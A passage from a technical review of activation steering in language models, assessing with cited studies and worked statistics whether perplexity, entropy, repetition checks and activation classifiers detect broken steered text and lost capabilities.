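| Qwen, formality, 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, formality, 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Qwen, formality, 0.6 | 1.15 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
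| Qwen, random, 0.4 | 5,834 | 8.67 | 0.97 |

On Llama, detection AUC never exceeded 0.65 for steered text whose perplexity was within 15% of normal. Detection became reliable only as the text moved further from normal, and was nearly perfect once the text was incoherent. Steering along the random direction was about as detectable as steering along the meaningful ones, so the classifier was probably responding to a general disturbance and not to the concept.

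On Qwen, steering toward formality or complexity often lowered perplexity, with ratios between 0.72 and 0.90 at α up to 0.4. Pletenev attributes this to more generic phrasing. A measure that counted only increases would treat these texts as better than normal, so he used a two-sided distortion:

d = |ln(steered perplexity / unsteered perplexity)|

Halving perplexity and doubling it both give a d of 0.69, and an unchanged perplexity gives 0.

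Even the perplexity ratio did not reveal a serious failure. When Qwen was steered toward formality at α = 0.6, one completion in ten collapsed into repetition such as "singular and singularly singular", but the ratio was only 1.15. Scoring the text with a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave almost the same ratio, 1.13, so the result did not depend on using Qwen to score text from its own model family. Presumably the loops lowered the average while other strange passages raised it.

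The distortion was smaller at α = 0.6 than at α = 0.4, even though far more completions had collapsed at 0.6. The ratio rose from 0.72 at 0.4 to 1.15 at 0.6. If it changed smoothly, it equalled 1 at some strength in between, and the distortion there was zero although the text had already become generic and might have begun to loop.

Pletenev therefore added a rule that checks each completion separately and rejects a setting if more than 5% are empty or so repetitive that fewer than half of their four-word sequences are distinct. On Qwen, the rule removed formality at 0.6 and complexity at 0.8. On Llama, it removed no settings beyond those a perplexity limit had already caught, so perplexity can be enough where loops are rare.

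### Detectable steering without obvious damage

Ardoin and colleagues got better results with a similar idea. They steered with random vectors in which 99.7% of the entries were zero, then trained a small neural network to tell which of two vectors had produced a text. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. For whole texts, F1 was 99% to 100% for two models with about 8 billion parameters and 84% to 85% for one with 1 billion. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 99.1% to 89.3%.

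Model size may partly explain the difference from Pletenev's results. Ardoin and colleagues' method worked less well on smaller models, and Pletenev tested only models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The tasks also differ. Telling two steered models apart may be easier than telling steered text from unsteered text, because both vectors can leave distinctive traces.

To check quality, Ardoin and colleagues used a classifier trained to rate text as low, medium or high quality, and turned its output into a score from 0 to 1. Averaged over four models, steering changed the score by −0.9% for answers to everyday questions and +3.8% for continuations of news articles. Perplexity changed much more in some cases:

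| Model and task | Perplexity, unsteered → steered | Quality score, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, questions | 8.12 → 17.99 | 0.55 → 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions | 6.92 → 7.26 | 0.65 → 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, questions | 8.49 → 6.85 | 0.81 → 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, news | 9.76 → 8.27 | 0.69 → 0.74 |

Ardoin and colleagues read the Ministral answers and found no disruption of meaning, even though perplexity had doubled. This supports their view that perplexity here measures distance from the original model more than quality. Still, Ministral's quality score fell by 13%, so the steering may have done some harm. The classifier is also imprecise, and they acknowledge that it penalises some formatting and could give degraded text a high score.

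The steering experiments also used a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. The penalty discourages loops, the failure that perplexity is most likely to miss, and can raise perplexity by itself. A detector tested with the penalty might do worse without it.

### Fluent text that has gone wrong

Some failures may hardly affect surprisal or repetition. Braun and colleagues found that strong steering first made models invent facts that suited the target, and later made them repeat themselves. In one example, a small Llama model steered toward positive sentiment summarized a news article about criticism of the airline Finnair, which had wrongly denied flying over Ukraine. The summary said that people had praised the airline for reassuring passengers. It repeats a few phrases but is mostly readable, and a reader can find the error only by comparing it with the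 article. Steering for sentiment caused more invented facts than steering for simple language did.

Long texts can also drift away from their subject while remaining well written. For *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) made an art installation in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct continues Joseph Conrad's sea novella *Typhoon* from its own output, steered between calm and stormy writing. Some passages repeat "sailors" over and over, while others introduce characters called Kael and Lyra under a sky with twin moons. A scoring model would probably assign low perplexity to the second kind of passage if given it on its own.

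Another language model judged 50% of unsteered passages degenerate. The rate was 65% for text steered with a fixed setting chosen for each step, and 58% when the system generated several steered candidates and picked the one closest to the desired storminess. Much of the degeneration therefore came from feeding the model its own output. Narrative drift was common under every method, but incoherence rose most with the fixed settings.

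### Predicting failure from activations

Activations can reveal steering failure before the model has finished writing. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered responses from three models with between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts such as using emojis and writing like a lawyer. GPT-5 nano labelled each response as under-steered if the concept was missing, successful if the response was coherent and included the concept, or over-steered if it failed to answer the prompt coherently. On 600 responses, its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (kappa 0.83).

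The prediction method works as follows:

1. Generate up to six tokens with steering.
2. Run the unsteered model over the same tokens, so that any difference in activations comes from the steering vector.
3. Compare the two sets of activations at the first, second, fourth and sixth tokens and at seven layers.
4. Feed these comparisons, α and the length of the steering vector into a set of decision trees that predicts the label.

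The trees found 87% to 93% of over-steered responses. They were worse at recognising successful responses, mistaking 20% to 37% of them for under-steered ones. That confusion matters less for detecting broken text, since both labels describe coherent responses. The first two tokens provided more than 75% of the predictive signal with difference-of-means vectors. The direction the activations moved was more informative than the distance.

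Some of this success comes from knowing how strong the steering is, so Fan and colleagues also trained trees on α and the vector's length alone. The table gives F1 averaged over the three labels for difference-of-means steering.

| Model | Known concepts: strength and length only | Known concepts: all features | New concepts: strength and length only | New concepts: all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
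| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

For concepts in the training data, activations added almost nothing on Llama. They helped more with new concepts, where the right steering strength is unknown. This is good evidence that early activations contain information about failure. However, the study didn't test next-token entropy or perplexity, so it can't establish whether those signals, which are easier to compute, would have worked as well.

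Wei and colleagues trained their own classifiers on activations averaged over whole passages. The classifiers separated degenerate from clean text with an AUC between 0.95 and 0.998. These scores are probably optimistic, because the training examples were clear cases that a second language model had verified. Most of the clean examples were also Conrad's own paragraphs, so a classifier could partly succeed by distinguishing Conrad's writing from Llama's.

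They also used a classifier during generation to reject candidate passages that it flagged. With the longest context, this cut the number of degenerate passages by a factor of two to three, even in runs of more than 8,000 passages. But the text followed the intended course of the storm less closely, with the correlation falling from 0.96 to 0.79, because rejection left fewer candidates to choose from.

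### False alarms

When broken texts are rare, most of the texts that an accurate detector flags can still be sound. Suppose a steered model writes 1,000 texts, 50 of them broken, and a detector flags 90% of the broken texts and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 45 broken texts and 95 sound ones, so only 32% of the flagged texts are broken.

| Share of texts broken | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
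|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

An alarm based on entropy or perplexity is most likely to be correct at steering strengths where half the output is broken, but anyone reading a few samples there would notice the problem anyway. At the moderate strengths people want to use, most alarms would be false. Experiments that include many extreme strengths, as Fan and colleagues' did, can therefore make such an alarm look more useful than it would be in practice.

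None of these studies measures how many incoherent or repetitive steered texts a perplexity or entropy threshold catches and how many good ones it wrongly flags. The 90% and 10% in the example are invented. For perplexity, the false-alarm rate could well be higher when the steering aims at unusual writing.

Small samples cause the opposite problem, which is missing failures. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) sets the steering strength by having GPT-4o mini rate the coherence of 20 responses, and rejects a strength if more than one response falls below a threshold. This is better than using an average, because a few bad texts can't hide behind many good ones. But if 5% of responses are broken, the chance of finding at most one in a sample of 20 is

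0.95²⁰ + 20 · 0.05 · 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.74

Even a perfect judge would therefore accept the steering strength 74% of the time. If 20% of responses are broken, the chance of accepting it falls to 7%. A sample of 20 responses can rule out severe damage but not occasional collapse.

### Combining the checks

If we add a second check to the example with 1,000 texts, with the same accuracy and independent errors, requiring both checks to flag a text leaves about 41 true alarms and 10 false ones, but misses 9 or 10 broken texts instead of 5. Accepting a flag from either check raises false alarms from 95 to about 180. In practice, requiring both flags would help less if the checks tended to flag the same unusual but sound texts.

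It is better to flag a text when it fails either the repetition check or the high-surprisal check than to require both, because loops trigger the first and word salad triggers the second. Each threshold should be set so that it rarely flags sound text. Repetition is well suited to this because human text rarely loops; in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, only 0.28% of human passages ended in a loop. If a repetition check caught 45 of 50 loops and wrongly flagged 1% of sound texts, 83% of the texts it flagged would be loops.

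The evidence therefore favours checking every text for repeated word sequences first, as Pletenev's rule does. The threshold for repetition should be based on unsteered texts of the same kind and length, since poems and simple summaries contain more repetition than news does.

A second check would measure the text's surprisal under an outside model, with the prompt included, and should use an unsteered model prompted to show the same behaviour as the baseline. Someone should read a high-surprisal text before rejecting it, because the sock sentence and a jumble could both exceed the same limit. Measuring surprisal over short stretches as well as the whole text would help to find a brief collapse.

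Next-token entropy has less support as a warning signal. It tends to reveal loops late, and neither high nor low entropy identifies an invented fact. If an experimenter has access to activations, a classifier like Fan and colleagues' is better supported for early warning, but it would need testing at the steering strength in use, where most responses are sound.

Finally, a human or a capable language model should check whether the flagged texts make sense and compare them with their source if there is one. They should also read a random sample of the texts that passed, to estimate how many failures the automatic checks missed.

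## Whether entropy and perplexity reveal lost capabilities

A steered model can avoid loops and nonsense but still have lost knowledge or the ability to reason. Surprisal reveals this loss only when wrong answers are less predictable than right ones, and often they aren't.

### Why wrong answers can look normal

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, consider a model that chooses between two answers and always gives its choice a probability of 1 − γ. Its entropy, and the surprisal of the answer it gives, are

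entropy = −(1 − γ) log(1 − γ) − γ log γ

surprisal of its own answer = −log(1 − γ)

The formulas for entropy and perplexity don't include accuracy. If steering cut the model's accuracy from 90% to 60% without changing its confidence, both measures would stay the same.

An outside scoring model that predicts the right answer would assign higher surprisal to a wrong one, but averaging over a long text makes the difference small. Suppose a 200-token explanation averages 1 nat per token, and its final answer, which is right, has a surprisal of 0.5 nats. Replacing that answer with a wrong one at 5 nats raises the average to only 1.02 nats and perplexity from 2.72 to 2.78.

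An experimenter who has an answer key can instead measure the surprisal of the correct answers under the steered model. If a is the model's accuracy, the average is

−a log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) log γ

Perplexity depends on both accuracy and confidence. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident has an average loss of 0.47 nats. One that is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident averages 0.42, so the less accurate model has the better perplexity. Steering that made a model less confident could therefore improve its perplexity while lowering its accuracy.

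Long answers make single mistakes even harder to see. Veličković and colleagues prove this for transformers that have to copy a string of 0s and 1s. In transformers of the usual design, changing one bit of the input affects the output less and less as the string gets longer. If a model confidently copies some string at every length, then once the string is long enough, the model will write the same copy even after one bit of the input changes, and so will get that bit wrong. Yet the average surprisal of the correct copy can get arbitrarily close to −log(1 − γ) or fall below it, as if the model had made no mistake.

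For example, suppose a model copies a string of bits and gets one wrong, having given the correct value of that bit a probability of 0.001 and the correct value of every other bit 0.999. The perplexity of the correct copy is about 2 for a 10-bit string and 1.008 for a 1,000-bit string. The copy the model writes has low surprisal throughout, because the model gave the wrong bit a probability of 0.999 too.

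Perplexity can still be a good guide to accuracy on familiar inputs. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, copies with lower perplexity were usually more accurate (correlation −0.94). On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities. Steering might resemble the test on long strings if it moves activations outside the region seen in training, but none of these experiments used steering.

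### Surprisal and MMLU under honesty steering

Herbster and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they measured both surprisal and benchmark scores for the same steering methods. Their two selective methods change a token's position ρ along the steering direction only if it is below the boundary m:

target method: ρ ← μ + ασ

mirror method: ρ ← ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ρ over examples of the wanted behaviour. The target method moves every token below the boundary to the same place, while the mirror method moves a token more the further it is below the boundary.

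Steering Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty with the target method lowered its MMLU accuracy from 82.2% to 65.8%. Yet the surprisal of its honesty answers, measured under the unsteered model, was lowest near the setting that caused this loss.

The MMLU and surprisal results concern the same model and method, and probably the same setting. For MMLU, Herbster and colleagues steered layer 26 at α = 36, at every token including the prompt. They report the lowest surprisal "near" this setting but don't specify the layer or token positions for that measurement. They used the best layer for the matching measurement on Qwen, so they probably did for Llama too.

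However, surprisal was measured on the openings of replies in which the deceptively prompted model had to account for a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, whereas MMLU consists of ordinary exam questions. Herbster and colleagues attribute the loss to unnecessary steering of neutral text, where many tokens fall below the honesty boundary in Llama.

The formulas may explain why the target method did more damage than the mirror method, which lost only about 3 points. If the boundary is at 0 and the target is at 10, the target method moves a neutral token at −0.1 by 10.1, while the mirror method at α = 4 moves it by 0.8.

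The replies that the steering was meant to change had low surprisal, even though the steered model did much worse on other tasks. But nobody measured the surprisal of its answers to neutral questions, and it may have been abnormal. The target method also lowered scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks of open-ended answers, so the damage was not confined to multiple-choice questions.

Surprisal looks no more reliable in the other combinations. The table compares the surprisal of replies in the steered task with the change in MMLU accuracy at the chosen setting.

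| Model, behaviour and method | Surprisal under the unsteered model | MMLU change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty, target | Lowest near the chosen strength | −16 |
| Llama, honesty, mirror | Lowest near the chosen strength | −3 |
| Llama, honesty, fixed vector | Rises at higher strengths | −13 |
| Llama, compassion, target | Lowest near the chosen strength | −4 |
| Llama, compassion, mirror | Lowest near the chosen strength | −0.1 |
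| Llama, compassion, fixed vector | Lowest near the chosen strength | −7 |
| Qwen, honesty, target | Well above the honest baseline | within 0.6 |

Among the five combinations with the lowest surprisal near the chosen strength, the drop in MMLU accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 16 points. On Qwen, the mismatch was the opposite, as surprisal stayed close to that of the unsteered model's deceptive answers but MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

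### Fluency and capability across 23 methods

Much more evidence exists on judged fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, introduce SteerScope, a set of 15 measures of steering's effects and reliability. They applied it to 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the models mention concepts from a list of 500.

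GPT-4o mini rated the fluency of responses of up to 128 tokens on a scale from 0 to 2. It separately rated how relevant each response was to the instruction. The researchers tested capabilities with MMLU, easy problems from the MATH benchmark, the SuperGLUE language-understanding tasks, and IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response follows exact instructions.

Most side effects grew as steering expressed the concept more strongly. Any steering method that expressed the concept better than the better of two prompting baselines also had a larger average side effect. The strongest methods still produced quite fluent text, as the table shows for a selection of methods. All its columns use 0-to-2 scales and compare the steered model with the unsteered one on English prompts.

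| Model and method | Gain in concept | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 2B, difference of means | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 2B, main direction of contrast (LAT) | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 2B, trained change to a few dimensions (LoReFT) | 1.21 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 2B, trained imitation of prompting (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
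| 9B, trained single direction (ReFT-r1) | 1.24 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| 9B, one fixed prompt for all concepts | 1.45 | −0.03 | 0.51 |

LoReFT and A-PSR barely affected fluency in the smaller model but made its answers much less relevant, while LAT harmed fluency more than relevance. With prompts in four other languages, A-PSR reduced relevance by more (0.58) and fluency by less (0.05).

Some of the relevance lost under steering comes from the model changing the subject to the concept, rather than from lost capability. The fixed prompt in the last row, which instructs the model to include the concept even if it has nothing to do with the question, lowered relevance by 0.51 without any change to the activations.

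The capability benchmarks are less open to this objection. When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods by each side effect, the rankings agreed only partly for the 2-billion-parameter model and better for the larger one. The researchers suggest that the smaller model fails the harder questions even without steering, so it has less ability to lose. Fluency and capability both tended to decline at high steering strengths, but a method's rank on one measure did not reliably predict its rank on another.

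Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tasks. When the researchers reversed the steering in the smaller model on MMLU, some of the gains disappeared or became losses. The gains therefore depended on the concept's direction, not on just any small disturbance. Measures based on KL divergence may not distinguish the two directions, because near α = 0 the divergence is about the same for α and −α. Two settings could diverge equally from the unsteered model while one raises accuracy and the other lowers it.

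### When coherence and accuracy fall together

Accuracy and coherence both fell sharply in one steering experiment. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a description such as "be funny" into settings for sparse-autoencoder features. They steered two Llama models toward 14 styles while the models wrote out their reasoning on 171 MMLU questions, three per subject. GPT-4o mini rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 on coherence and on how well it showed the requested style.

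| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unsteered | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, unsteered | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

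The link between coherence and accuracy was much weaker for individual responses than these averages suggest. The correlation was 0.30 for the smaller model and 0.31 for the larger one, so coherence accounted for about 9% of the variation in whether an answer was right. The least coherent responses were still right 30% to 35% of the time, somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing, and the most coherent were wrong 10% to 30% of the time.

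Styles with better coherence did not always have better accuracy. In the smaller model, steering toward humour gave a coherence of 1.4 and an accuracy of 32.2%. Steering toward an educational style gave a slightly better coherence of 1.7 but a lower accuracy of 24.7%, about the level of guessing.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that incoherence directly predicts the loss of reasoning, but a correlation of 0.3 is too weak to support much of that claim. Part of the correlation comes from the scoring, which counted a response as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer. A rambling response might therefore fail even if the model could have answered correctly. The researchers also tested only the tool's default strength, and milder steering might have affected one measure and not the other.

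The test format probably matters too. When a model reasons in writing, a breakdown in the text can make the answer wrong. SteerScope takes its MMLU answers from the probabilities of the options, with no written reasoning, so the test can detect the model's knowledge even if its prose would have been poor.

Neither study measured entropy or surprisal. A judge may rate repetitive text and jumbled text as equally incoherent even though their surprisal is very different. So even a strong correlation between judged coherence and accuracy would not show that perplexity tracks accuracy.

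### Entropy in reasoning traces

The best evidence that an entropy profile can contain information about whether an answer is correct comes from unsteered models that reason at length before answering. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) splits each chain of reasoning into steps at the blank lines and averages next-token entropy within each step. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, entropy in correct solutions fluctuated at first, steadied, and then fell almost to zero near the answer. In incorrect solutions, it stayed roughly flat, with occasional spikes.

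They then rescaled each solution's entropies to run from 0 to 1, computed their variance and counted the jumps between neighbouring steps that were more than three standard deviations from the solution's average change. For each problem, they sampled five solutions and used a measure to select one. The table gives the resulting accuracy on AIME 2025 for three models.

| Solution selected | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
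|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Lowest entropy | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Fewest large jumps | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Highest variance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Lowest variance | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

In the best solutions, the information rate changed smoothly from step to step but was uneven overall. Treating a steady rate as a sign of good reasoning would have meant picking the solutions with the lowest variance, which did worse than average. How the rate changed over a solution was also more useful than how high it was, since choosing the solutions with the lowest entropy made Qwen3-8B less accurate.

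The gains are uneven, though. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the improvement from 0.40 to 0.53 is four more correct answers, and the improvement for Qwen3-8B in the row for fewest jumps is less than one answer. On HMMT 2025, another competition, the Llama-based model did best with the lowest variance (0.27) and worse than average with the highest (0.18 against 0.20). A rival measure of the model's confidence beat both of Gwak and colleagues' measures on AIME for the smaller Qwen3 models, although they describe theirs as consistently better than the alternatives. In a shorter version of the study, *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), high variance helped Qwen3-8B on AIME too, while smoothness between steps had mixed effects.

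This is evidence that entropy carries some information about correctness. It does not transfer directly to steering, because the selection compares several attempts by one model at the same problem. Steering could change the entropy profile without affecting correctness, for instance by making the model write shorter steps or finish in a different style. It could also produce a confident wrong solution whose entropy falls smoothly to zero. A useful test would check whether the profile's shape still separates right from wrong solutions within each steering strength, and whether a rule fitted at α = 0 still works at higher α.

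### Testing capabilities directly

Surprisal and judged fluency cannot replace capability tests, so anyone relying on a steered model has to test what it can do. The tests should use the same model, layer, steering strength and token positions as the intended application, because the honesty steering harmed Llama but not Qwen.

Some of the tasks should be unrelated to the steered behaviour, because Llama's loss appeared on such tasks. A reasonable set would include factual questions, mathematics problems that require written reasoning, instructions that a program can check, and samples of the work the model will do. Scoring factual questions from both the option probabilities and written answers would help separate lost knowledge from trouble expressing it. Responses without a usable answer should be counted separately.

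The unsteered model should answer the same questions as the steered one, with and without a prompt asking for the behaviour. In Sprejer and colleagues' experiment, prompting did not reduce accuracy, so the requested styles probably did not cause the drop under steering.

Using the same questions with and without steering also makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose a model answers 820 of 1,000 questions correctly without steering and 790 with it. If the two runs used different questions, the 3-percentage-point difference would be about 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With the same questions, the experimenter can count the answers that changed. If 60 went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the net loss of 30 is more than three times its standard error of about 9.5 (√90). A test of 171 questions would often miss a loss of this size.

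Testing several steering strengths, including weak ones, would show where capability loss begins and whether mild steering helps. Recording the surprisal of every response in these runs would also make it possible to compare surprisal with correctness on the same steered answers, a comparison missing from Herbster and colleagues' results.
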